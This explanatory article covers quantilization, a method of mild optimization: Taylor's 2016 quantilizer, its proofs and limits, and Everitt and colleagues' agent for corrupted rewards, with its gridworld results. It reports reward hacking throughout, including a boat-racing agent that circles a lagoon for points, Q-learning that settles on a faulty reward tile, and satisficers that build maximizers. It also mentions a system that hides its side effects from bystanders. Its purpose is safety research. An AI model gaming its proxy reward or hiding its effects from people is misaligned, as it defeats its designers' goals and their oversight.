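# Quantilization after 2016: its use in academic research and its influence on AI training

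## What is a quantilizer, and what was it meant to prevent?

Quantilization is a way for an AI system, called a quantilizer, to pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. The quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful human, might take, instead of taking the action that scores highest.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the theory of making advanced AI safe. Taylor's first forum post on it is dated 28 September 2015 in the list of posts on LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a discussion site for AI safety and related subjects. In November 2015, MIRI's *New paper* announced *Quantilizers*, the paper that sets out the method in full. It appeared at the workshop on AI, Ethics and Society at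 AAAI-16, a large academic AI conference. The bibliographic index RankDBLP lists the workshop as held on 13 February 2016 in Phoenix, Arizona. The LessWrong page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something an engineer could build.

### Maximizers and imperfect goals

AI researchers often model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action. For example, if an agent's utility is the number of dollars it receives, a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 50. A maximizer would therefore choose the bet over a sure $40 but not over a sure $60.

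A maximizer can cause harm when its utility function leaves out something the designers care about. MIRI's announcement gives the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market. Its utility function counts only profit, so a plan that crashes the market incurs no penalty for the crash. Profit here is a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what the designers want. The true reward, which the agent does not observe, is how good the outcome is by the designers' actual standard, including the effects of a crash.

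Suppose a human trader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a ruinous crash and profiting from it, and that no other action earns as much. An employer who gives the same job to a maximizer gets the crash every time, because the maximizer always picks the most profitable action, however rarely a human would choose it.

A measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimizes it as a target, a general pattern known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure from people who use it for control. In a familiar story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

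Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The cobra story is an example of the adversarial kind, in which other agents with their own goals corrupt the measure. In the causal kind, someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades by rewriting them. The regressional kind can occur without a mistake or an opponent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional in ability than in height.

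Quantilizers are mainly a response to the extremal kind, in which strong optimization pushes a system into conditions where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Taylor's example in *Another view of quantilizers* is a paperclip factory. Among ordinary factories, those that make more paperclips tend to serve their owners better. But a factory that makes an astronomically large number of them is probably a disaster for its owner, because it would use up metal and energy needed for other things. Observing ordinary factories would not reveal this. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point about AI systems, where a proxy can look sound under weak optimization and then fail abruptly when optimization becomes strong.

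### Policies, reinforcement learning and RLHF

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take in each situation. A chess program's policy assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. Human behaviour is also a policy in this sense, though nobody can write it down in full.

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number as reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. Because it learns only from that number, an error in the number becomes an error in its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) demonstrates this with a simulated agent that moves around a grid of tiles. The good tiles are worth 0.9, and one faulty tile shows a reward of 1 but is really worth 0. In one set-up, a standard algorithm called Q-learning learned to stay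 on the faulty tile, averaging 0.923 in observed reward and less than 0.01 in true reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same procedure to language models. The language model is the policy, and an answer to a user is an action. Developers want helpful and accurate answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* explains that judging those qualities is expensive because people have to check each answer carefully. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

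That score is a proxy reward, and Goodhart's law applies to it. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward overoptimization. One common precaution is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for diverging from the original model.

### Settling for good enough

An obvious alternative to maximizing is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for an option that is good enough. For example, a satisficer might sell a house to the first buyer who offers more than $300,000 instead of holding out for the best offer. Satisficing is one informal version of mild optimization, or pursuing a goal without taking it to an extreme. In its announcement, MIRI acknowledges the appeal of satisficing, since an agent that looks for good strategies rather than the very best seems less likely to hit on an outlandish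 one.

However, a threshold excludes only options that score below it. If the trading system has a target of $1,000 profit, sensible investing may reach it, and crashing the market does too. The satisficing rule accepts both and gives no basis for choosing between them.

Stuart Armstrong raised a further difficulty in a 2011 forum post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Armstrong's satisficer stops once its expected utility reaches a set level. With a target of nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. If it can rewrite its own code, it could turn itself into a maximizer, which would achieve at least as much expected utility because it always makes the choice with the highest expected utility. Becoming a maximizer is therefore one way for the satisficer to reach its target, and it may be the easiest way if rewriting the code is simple and every other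 plan is complicated.

A reader of the post described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. An agent with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show, where a coin toss decides whether it receives eight paperclips or moves on to a second round. In the second round, it can accept nine paperclips, or refuse them and receive ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, because nine meets its target. Its expected result before the toss is therefore the average of eight and nine, or 8.5, which falls short. A maximizer would refuse the nine and receive ten, for an expected result of 9.

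Other readers objected that this depends on how one defines a satisficer. If the utility function stops rising at nine paperclips, the agent gains nothing from a tenth and has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and the two sides eventually agreed that their remaining disagreement was about terminology.

Another worry in the same discussion does not depend on the definition. A satisficer can leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximizer to do the job, and that machine may keep gathering resources long after the satisficer has met its target and stopped. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, also concludes that a satisficing rule allows any means that meets the target, which can include building a maximizer.

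### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor's proposal keeps the idea of a good-enough action but changes how the agent picks one. A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution over actions, a proxy reward, and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. For the base distribution, MIRI's announcement suggests taking a set of actions and weighting each by how likely a human is to perform it. Given these inputs, a *q*-quantilizer works as follows.

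1. It starts from the base distribution, which gives each action *a* a probability *p*(*a*).
2. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, best first.
3. It goes down the ranking until the base probabilities of the actions so far add up to *q*, and discards the rest.
4. It draws one action at random from those that remain, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The surviving actions have a total base probability of *q*, so the last step divides each of their probabilities by *q*. An action inside the top fraction gets probability *p*(*a*)/*q*, and an action outside it gets zero. If the cut splits an action's probability, the action keeps only the part above the cut.

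"The top 10 per cent" therefore means 10 per cent of the probability, not a tenth of the possible actions. A thousand strange plans that a human would almost never attempt make up almost none of that 10 per cent, however well they score.

The stock-market case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the human trader has five possible actions, with the invented probabilities and profits below.

| Action | Profit (proxy reward) | Human trader (*q* = 1) | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 | Maximizer |
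|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set off a crash and profit from it | $5,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Invest after long research | $3,000 | 3.99% | 39.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Invest after brief research | $1,000 | 6% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Buy an index fund | $300 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Leave the money in the bank | $10 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 0.1-quantilizer earns far more ordinary profit than the human because it never leaves the money idle and always does some research. It sets off the crash with probability 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the human's rate and a thousandth of the maximizer's.

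An action's probability ratio is the probability that an agent takes it divided by its probability under the base distribution. For a *q*-quantilizer, this ratio never exceeds 1/*q*, whatever the proxy reward is, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what the base distribution would cause.

At *q* = 1, the quantilizer discards nothing and imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks, the average proxy reward and the chance of the crash both rise. Once *q* reaches 1 in 10,000, only the crash remains, and the quantilizer chooses it every time, as the maximizer does.

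Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that even in that limit, a quantilizer can choose only actions to which the base distribution gives a probability above zero, known as the distribution's support. If a scheme for emptying the exchange's accounts has a base probability of exactly zero, a quantilizer will not choose it at any value of *q*, though an ordinary maximizer with free choice of actions could still find it.

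A quantilizer's designers do not have to know which actions are dangerous for it to work. *Embedded Agency* compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Picking at random is very likely safe, even for someone who cannot tell a rotten apple from a sound one. More precisely, Taylor's post on Goodhart's law assumes that the proxy is a reasonable estimate of the true reward on average across the base distribution, though it may be badly wrong about any single action. A maximizer will seek out an action on which the estimate is far too high, while a quantilizer has only a limited probability of choosing one.

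Finding a base distribution that deserves such trust is harder. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests training a language model on human writing and prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. But Jermyn notes that the model may instead produce the plan of someone who merely believes they are good, which would fit the prompt equally well.

MIRI's answer to the problem with satisficers also relies on this dependence on the base distribution. Building a maximizer can be an excellent way to clear a satisficer's threshold, but it is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If a human trader would hand the account to an unrestricted maximizer with probability 1 in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so with probability at most 1 in 1,000, however profitable the move looks. But if human traders would hand over the account one time in ten, and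 the proxy reward ranked the handover first, the 0.1-quantilizer would do it every time.

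## What did the 2016 paper prove, and what did it concede?

Taylor's paper proves a limit on how much harm a quantilizer can do compared with its base distribution. It also proves that no other rule with the same limit has a higher expected proxy reward. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates both theorems with full proofs. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it described the paper's limitations, which concern the choice of base distribution, repeated decisions, and ordinary actions with extreme consequences.

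### The cost bound

Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action *a*, meaning the harm that the proxy reward leaves out. The designers only have to assume that this cost is never negative, so an action may be worse than its proxy reward suggests but never better.

Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that a *q*-quantilizer takes action *a*. This is at most *p*(*a*)/*q*, where *p*(*a*) is the action's base probability. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

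Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The left side of the inequality is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. The proof requires non-negative costs because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

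If the cost is 1 for a market crash and 0 for everything else, the same formula gives an upper limit on the probability of a crash. In the trading example, the probability equals this limit for both quantilizers. It is 1 in 1,000 for *q* = 0.1 and 1 in 100 for *q* = 0.01.

A tenfold increase in harm can still outweigh the extra profit. Suppose that a crash in the previous section's invented trading example does $6 million of damage to other people.

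| Trader | Expected profit | Expected damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (*q* = 1) | $834 | $600 | $234 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | $6,797 | $6,000 | $797 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | $52,970 | $60,000 | −$7,030 |
| Maximizer | $5,000,000 | $6,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The 0.1-quantilizer does better than the human here, but the 0.01-quantilizer does much worse. Designers couldn't tell this from the profit column alone, because profit rises all the way down the table. To choose *q* sensibly, they need some estimate of the average hidden harm from the base distribution. If that harm is large, or if most of the base actions earn about the same, imitating the human may be best.

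### Why no other rule does better

The optimality theorem concerns any rule *S* for choosing actions that satisfies the same cost bound. In symbols, suppose that for every non-negative cost function *c*,

E*_S_*[*c*] ≤ (1/*q*) × E*_p_*[*c*],

where E*_S_* is the average over the actions that *S* takes and E*_p_* is the average over the base distribution. Then E*_S_*[*U*] ≤ E*_Q_*[*U*], where *U* is the proxy reward and *Q* is the *q*-quantilizer. No rule that meets the bound has a higher expected proxy reward than the quantilizer.

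The proof first shows that *S* must keep every action's probability ratio at or below 1/*q*. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and *S* takes some action 20 times as often as the base distribution does. Under a cost function that is positive for that action and zero for all others, *S* has 20 times the base distribution's expected cost, which breaks the tenfold limit. The limit has to hold for every cost function, so *S* cannot take any action more than 10 times as often as the base distribution does.

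Each action's probability is therefore capped at *p*(*a*)/*q*. A *q*-quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy reward under those caps by giving the best-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

This also explains why a quantilizer chooses at random. If the trading system always invested after long research, which the human trader does only 3.99 per cent of the time, its rule would have a probability ratio of about 25, even though it might look cautious. If long research had some hidden flaw, such as a tendency to turn up illegal inside information, the system would run into it about 25 times as often as the human. A 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most ten times as often.

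*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the same result by assuming the worst cost function consistent with what the designers know, which is only that the base distribution's expected cost is at most some number *k*. For any rule, the worst case puts all the cost on the action with the highest probability ratio. A *q*-quantilizer's expected cost is then at most *k*/*q*, so its expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus *k*/*q*. In the trading example, *k* is $600, and the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee is $6,797 minus $6,000, or $797. Taylor also considered an agent that can decline to act, which should act only if this guarantee is positive.

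### When the guarantee fails

The theorem assumes that the designer knows very little about the hidden cost. A designer who knew that the crash was the only harmful action could forbid it and maximize profit over the rest. This would earn $3,000 every time with no damage, compared with the quantilizer's $797.

The guarantee also requires the agent to stay within the base distribution's support. An action with a base probability of zero adds nothing to the base distribution's expected cost, however harmful it is, so no multiple of that expected cost can limit the harm from taking it. Carey points out that this is a serious problem when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. Any exact angle has a probability of zero, so a rule that always picks a single best angle has no guarantee, even if it weighs resemblance to human demonstrations as well as the proxy reward. A quantilizer avoids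 the problem by drawing from a range of angles.

The assumption that costs are never negative is harder to defend. Taylor worried that ordinary actions might have very large good or bad effects through long chains of events, as when leaving home five minutes late causes or prevents a fatal accident. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions eventually do $1 million of harm and the other half do $1 million of good. On average, the person does no net harm. But a cost function that counts only the harms gives an average cost of $500,000. A bound of ten times that, or $5 million, rules out nothing, because no single action could cost more than $1 million.

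A quantilizer could do serious damage in this situation, because if the actions with the highest proxy reward happened to be mostly harmful, it would keep them and discard the beneficial actions that had balanced them. Taylor left open how often this would happen in practice. Carey later worked out what guarantees remain when hidden effects can be good as well as bad.

### Finding a suitable base distribution

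Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call the choice of base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from the whole distribution has to be safe, and a random draw from its top 1 per cent has to be likely to solve the task. Both may be possible for a task that people already do fairly well. But if a human would find a workable plan only one time in a million, a quantilizer would need a *q* of about one in a million to find one reliably. The bound would then allow a millionfold increase in harm, so a crash with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 could become certain.

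In one of MIRI's examples, an AI system told to reduce cancer rates might do so by increasing deaths from another illness, so that fewer people live long enough to develop cancer. MIRI expects a quantilizer to be less likely to choose this plan if it has a low probability under the base distribution. But real cures are rare in human behaviour too. If the base distribution gave the deadly plan a probability of one in a million and a real cure one in a billion, and both scored above everything else, a quantilizer that kept only those two would choose the deadly plan about 1,000 times as often as the cure.

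Taylor suggested a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, that could gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm. The designers require the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a restricted domain they choose. They would then have to know which parts of the world need protection, which the original method did not require.

### Repeated choices

The cost bound applies to a single decision. If an agent quantilizes each of *T* decisions separately, the probability of a particular sequence of actions can grow by a factor of up to 1/*q* at each step, and so by up to (1/*q*) to the power *T* over the whole sequence.

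Suppose a human trader takes an aggressive position on one day in ten, chosen at random. One such day is harmless, but ten in a row will crash the market. Over any given ten days, the human has a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing this. If the aggressive position has the highest expected profit, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each morning will take it every day, and the market is certain to crash. Each choice stays within the tenfold limit, but over ten days the limit multiplies to 10 billion.

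The problem disappears if the harms from separate days add up. Each day's expected harm is at most ten times the human's, so the total is too. But Taylor warned against assuming that harms add up, and described a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Unknown to its designers, another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. A sequence of trades could then spell out the code of a dangerous AI. No trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, so a designer who assumed that harms add up would expect at most twice the base distribution's harm. Taylor did not think that separate quantilization would lead to this outcome, but the example shows how badly the assumption can fail.

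An agent can avoid the compounding by quantilizing only once, over whole policies. It would rank complete ways of trading for the year by total expected profit and draw one from the top tenth. The probability ratio of the whole policy is then at most ten, however many days it covers.

Taylor compares the two approaches in a game with two rounds. In each round, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. Under the base distribution, all numbers are equally likely. With *q* at one eighth, a player who quantilizes each round separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Such pairs come up only one time in 64 under the base distribution, so if all the hidden harm lies in them, the player causes 64 times the base distribution's harm. A player who quantilizes over pairs draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and causes at most eight times the base distribution's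 harm.

The safer player also scores less, averaging about 1.67, compared with 1.875 for the other player and 1 for the base distribution. The gap widens as the game gets longer. Over 250 rounds, the base distribution averages 125 points, and a player who applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each round separately averages 237.5. A player who applies one to whole sequences averages only about 133, because good and bad rounds tend to cancel out, so even the top tenth of long random sequences score only slightly above average.

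Quantilizing over policies is also harder for the designers, who need a base distribution over complete ways of behaving and a way to predict the total reward of each one. They also have to trust the human for the whole period, since the bound now multiplies a year's expected harm instead of a day's. Taylor left for future research whether a weaker assumption about costs could make it acceptable to quantilize each decision separately while still ruling out the sequence of trades that spells out a program.

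### The mild optimization agenda

MIRI's 2016 paper *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* sets out eight research topics for systems much more capable than those of the time. One of them is mild optimization, which includes quantilization.

A modest goal is not enough to make a system a mild optimizer. In one of the agenda's examples, a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips uses every resource it can get to make sure that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors are working. In another, a system penalized for side effects puts the same unlimited effort into keeping bystanders from noticing it.

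Taylor and colleagues found informal precedents for mild optimization. Game developers limit how far ahead a computer opponent can search so that people enjoy playing against it, and machine learning engineers often stop training early so that a model does not fit its training data too closely. But nobody had a good way to measure how hard a system was optimizing, so it was difficult to penalize a system for optimizing too hard. Many systems in 2016 were mild optimizers only because they could not optimize harder, and Taylor and colleagues expected this to change as systems improved.

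In the agenda, Taylor and colleagues present quantilizers as a promising direction rather than a solution. They suggest that designers might be able to make mildness part of a system's goal, using assumptions about hidden costs like those behind the optimality theorem. They also call for work to extend quantilization to tasks where a base distribution is hard to specify. They propose testing designs on video games like the Atari classics, built with bugs that a clever player could exploit, to see which designs could score highly without exploiting them.

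## How did Everitt and colleagues use quantilization against corrupted rewards?

In 2017, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, with Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind, used quantilization as a defence against false reward signals. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, appeared at IJCAI, an international AI conference. They prove that an agent that chooses at random among high-reward states can do well in environments where more sophisticated agents do almost as badly as possible. The proof assumes that high rewards are common and false ones are rare. Their agent is quite different from Taylor's because the proof does not rely on a trusted human.

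### Environments with false rewards

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. On a grid of tiles, for example, each tile the agent can stand on is a state.

A corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) is an MDP with a corruption function, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there. The agent sees only this observed reward, which is its proxy reward. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

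One of the paper's examples is a boat-racing game on which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent in 2016. The agent learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. The paper models the game as a CRMDP whose corruption function raises the observed reward in the lagoon. Another example is an imaginary household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, where the corruption function makes the observed reward 1 whatever the true reward is.

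Errors like these are harder to handle than random noise. Noise averages out if the agent visits a state often enough, but the agent observes a reward of 1 every time it visits the shower.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment from the start. If the best tile on a grid is worth 0.9 per step and an agent settles on a tile worth nothing, its regret is 0.9 per step. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class of possible environments, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret it would have in any of them.

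### Why allowing for corruption is not enough

When every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can do well. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both rewards may be accurate, or they may be reversed. The robot observes the same rewards in either case, so it behaves the same way. Staying in the shower earns it a true reward of 1 per step if the observed rewards are accurate and 0 if they are reversed, while dividing its time equally between the rooms earns an average of 0.5 either way.

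The paper's no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this argument. For every environment, there is another with the same observed rewards in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r*. An agent that earns more true reward in one earns less in the other by the same amount. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent, and the robot that splits its time achieves exactly half.

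Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier with four assumptions.

- At most *q* states have a false reward.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it cannot fall into a trap.
- The agent can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High true rewards are common. At least half the states are worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more, and so on for every other level.

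Here *q* is a number of states. It is unrelated to the fraction *q* in Taylor's *q*-quantilizer.

Even with these assumptions, two idealized Bayesian agents can fail. Each starts with a probability for each possible environment and updates it as it observes more. One maximizes expected observed reward. The other treats observed rewards only as evidence, which may be false, and maximizes expected true reward. The paper proves that both can have a regret per step of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

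Suppose there are ten states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the second agent settles on the state its beliefs favour, say the one with an observed reward of 1. But the observations also fit an environment in which that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt, and high true rewards are as common as high observed ones. In that environment, the agent earns 0.1 per step when it could earn 1.

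This result concerns the worst case. An agent with sensible initial beliefs may do well in most environments it is likely to meet. But it always settles on the same state when it sees the same rewards, so its success depends on that state's reward being uncorrupted.

### Richer data as a remedy

Everitt and colleagues prefer to give the agent more information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no way to check the false reward it observes in the shower. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how valuable it is to stand in the shower.

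Suppose at most *q* states give false readings. The agent can work out a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states, since most of those must be right. If either condition holds for every state, an agent that maximizes expected true reward has regret per step that falls to zero over time.

Everitt and colleagues expect occasional careful human evaluations to meet this condition, because people can make them in a laboratory where the sensors are reliable. They expect the same of stories about human values, which an agent can encounter in many places. Watching a human act is less reliable, since it mostly reveals the value of nearby states. But these sources of data are often harder to provide than a simple reward signal, and they propose quantilization for an agent that has only the signal.

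### The quantilizing agent and its regret bound

The δ-quantilizing agent has a reward threshold δ between 0 and 1. It moves at random until it has visited every state at least once. Then it picks one of the states with an observed reward of at least δ, uniformly at random, goes to it and stays there.

Suppose that *m* states reach the threshold. At most *q* of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The rest are honest, so each is worth at least δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

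δ × (1 − *q*/*m*).

The fourth assumption puts a lower limit on *m*. If |*S*| is the total number of states, at least (1 − δ)|*S*| of them reach the threshold. The expected true reward is then at least

δ × (1 − *q*/((1 − δ)|*S*|)).

A higher threshold raises the reward from an honest state, but it also shortens the list, so a corrupt state on it is more likely to come up. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|). Both factors in the formula then equal 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|), and since no agent can earn more than 1 per step, the regret per step is at most

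1 − (1 − √(*q*/|*S*|))².

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the best threshold is one minus the square root of 0.001, or about 0.968. At least 32 states reach it, so the agent has at most about a 3 per cent chance of drawing the corrupt one. It can also lose up to 3 per cent of the reward by accepting states slightly below the maximum. Together, these losses give a regret of at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the Bayesian agents.

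The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common.

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold δ | Guaranteed true reward | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With quantilization, the regret per step also need not shrink over time, whereas with decoupled feedback it does. The agent never finds out whether the state it chose is corrupt, so it cannot correct a bad draw.

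The assumptions are strong, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that agents outside toy problems usually cannot stay in one state and keep collecting reward. They think some weaker version of the assumption that high rewards are common may hold in many practical situations. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* warns that the agent may lose much more when many states are corrupt or few have high reward.

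### Why the kind of randomness matters

Everitt and colleagues use Quicksort, a common method of sorting a list, to illustrate how choosing at random can improve a guarantee. For a list of *n* items, Quicksort takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps on average, but on the order of *n*² in the worst case. For 1,000 items, that is about 10,000 steps compared with a million. The slow cases are rare among random lists, but real lists are not random, and a simple version of Quicksort can be slow on a list that is already in order. If the list is shuffled first, no particular list is reliably slow.

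Corrupt states are a similar case. A false high reward attracts a maximizer, as in the lagoon and shower examples. If corrupt states were scattered at random, a maximizer would seldom settle on one, and choosing at random would gain nothing.

Many reinforcement learning programs already act at random some of the time. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random action. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, and gives more to actions with higher estimated values.

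Neither method protects against corruption the way the quantilizing agent does. Suppose one of two states shows a reward of 0.99 and is really worth that, while the other shows 1 and is worth nothing. Of 100 possible actions, one leads to the uncorrupted state and 99 lead to the corrupt one. Both methods favour the 99 actions, and even a random action leads to the corrupt state 99 times in 100. The quantilizing agent picks randomly between the two states instead of among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of settling on the uncorrupted one.

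### An agent that has to keep moving

The paper also defines a more general agent for environments where staying in one state is impossible or brings little reward. Drawing at random from a set of the highest-scoring policies would not be enough, because there may be thousands of policies that pass through the same corrupt state, and they could make up the entire set.

The general agent therefore looks at which states each policy gets its reward from. A state's contribution is the share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the state's observed reward. The agent works in three steps.

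1. It estimates the contribution of every state to every policy that chooses actions from the current state alone.
2. It matches policies with separate groups of states. Each state in a group must contribute at least δ divided by the size of the group, and the groups together must cover as many states as possible.
3. It draws one state at random from all the groups and follows the policy matched with that state's group.

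In one of the paper's examples, a policy cycles through four states and spends a quarter of its time in each. Two of the states show a reward of 1 and the other two show 0. The two states that show 1 account for a quarter of the policy's time each, so they form a valid group for δ = 0.5.

The agent is more likely to pick a policy with a larger group. This is deliberate, because a policy that collects reward from many states loses only part of it if one of them is corrupt. The guarantee has the same form as before, a true reward of at least δ × (1 − *q*/*m*), where *m* is now the number of states in all the groups.

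Everitt and colleagues call this agent unsuitable for practical use and leave a workable approximation to future research. Even the first step is infeasible, because on a grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves, there are about 300 quadrillion ways to assign one move to each tile, before counting policies that choose moves at random.

The guarantee can also be weak. If an agent must spend nine-tenths of its time travelling between unrewarding states, δ cannot exceed 0.1, so the guaranteed true reward is less than 0.1.

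Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilizer might do better in the boat race than this bound implies. Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so an agent willing to give up 20 per cent of its score could choose among many winning strategies. It would have to give up more if it could seize control of its own reward signal, because the false reward might be far higher than any true one.

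### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler agent on the grid described earlier, with its one faulty tile. They tried layouts with one, two and four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and made all other tiles worth 0.1. The agent could move in four directions or stay where it was.

They tested the quantilizing agent, at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, against two versions of Q-learning. One was ε-greedy and made a random move 10 per cent of the time, and the other used softmax. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average observed reward followed by the average true reward.

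| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

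With four good tiles, the quantilizing agents earned almost the same observed reward as Q-learning but more than 70 times as much true reward.

The quantilizing agents' results also varied widely from run to run. With four good tiles, the standard deviation of their true reward was between 0.32 and 0.39, compared with close to zero for Q-learning. A quantilizing agent makes one draw and keeps to it, so a single deployed agent would tend to do either well or very badly rather than achieve the average reward.

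The theory's recommended threshold for this grid is 0.8, because one tile in 25 is corrupt and 1 − √(1/25) = 0.8. The proof then requires at least five tiles that show 0.8 or more. Four good tiles and the faulty one make exactly five, so the guarantee of 0.64 applies. The agent earned 0.765.

With one good tile, only two tiles reach the threshold, so the guarantee of 0.64 no longer holds. The agent earned 0.049, compared with 0.378 at the lowest threshold. The shortage of good tiles does not explain such a low score, because an agent that followed the definition would choose the good tile half the time and earn about 0.45. The shortage also does not explain why a lower threshold helped, since the ordinary tiles are worth only 0.1 and all three thresholds leave the same two tiles on the list.

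An agent would score 0.049 if it settled on the good tile in about one run in 20. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varies with the number of good tiles, but they do not explain the 0.049 score. One possibility is that the program did not select tiles exactly as the definition describes. With two and four good tiles, the definition predicts scores of 0.6 and 0.72, and the measured scores are reasonably close.

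The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reports only the results for four good tiles and states that the different thresholds perform similarly. It leaves out how badly the recommended threshold did when good tiles were scarce.

### How the agent differs from Taylor's

Taylor's quantilizer draws from what a trusted human might do. The δ-quantilizing agent is mathematically a Taylor quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over states, so it gives every high-reward state the same probability. On the grid with four good tiles, the uniform distribution gives the faulty tile a probability of 1 in 25. The agent keeps the top fifth of the tiles, so by Taylor's bound, that probability can grow at most fivefold, to 1 in 5, which equals the *q*/*m* in the regret bound.

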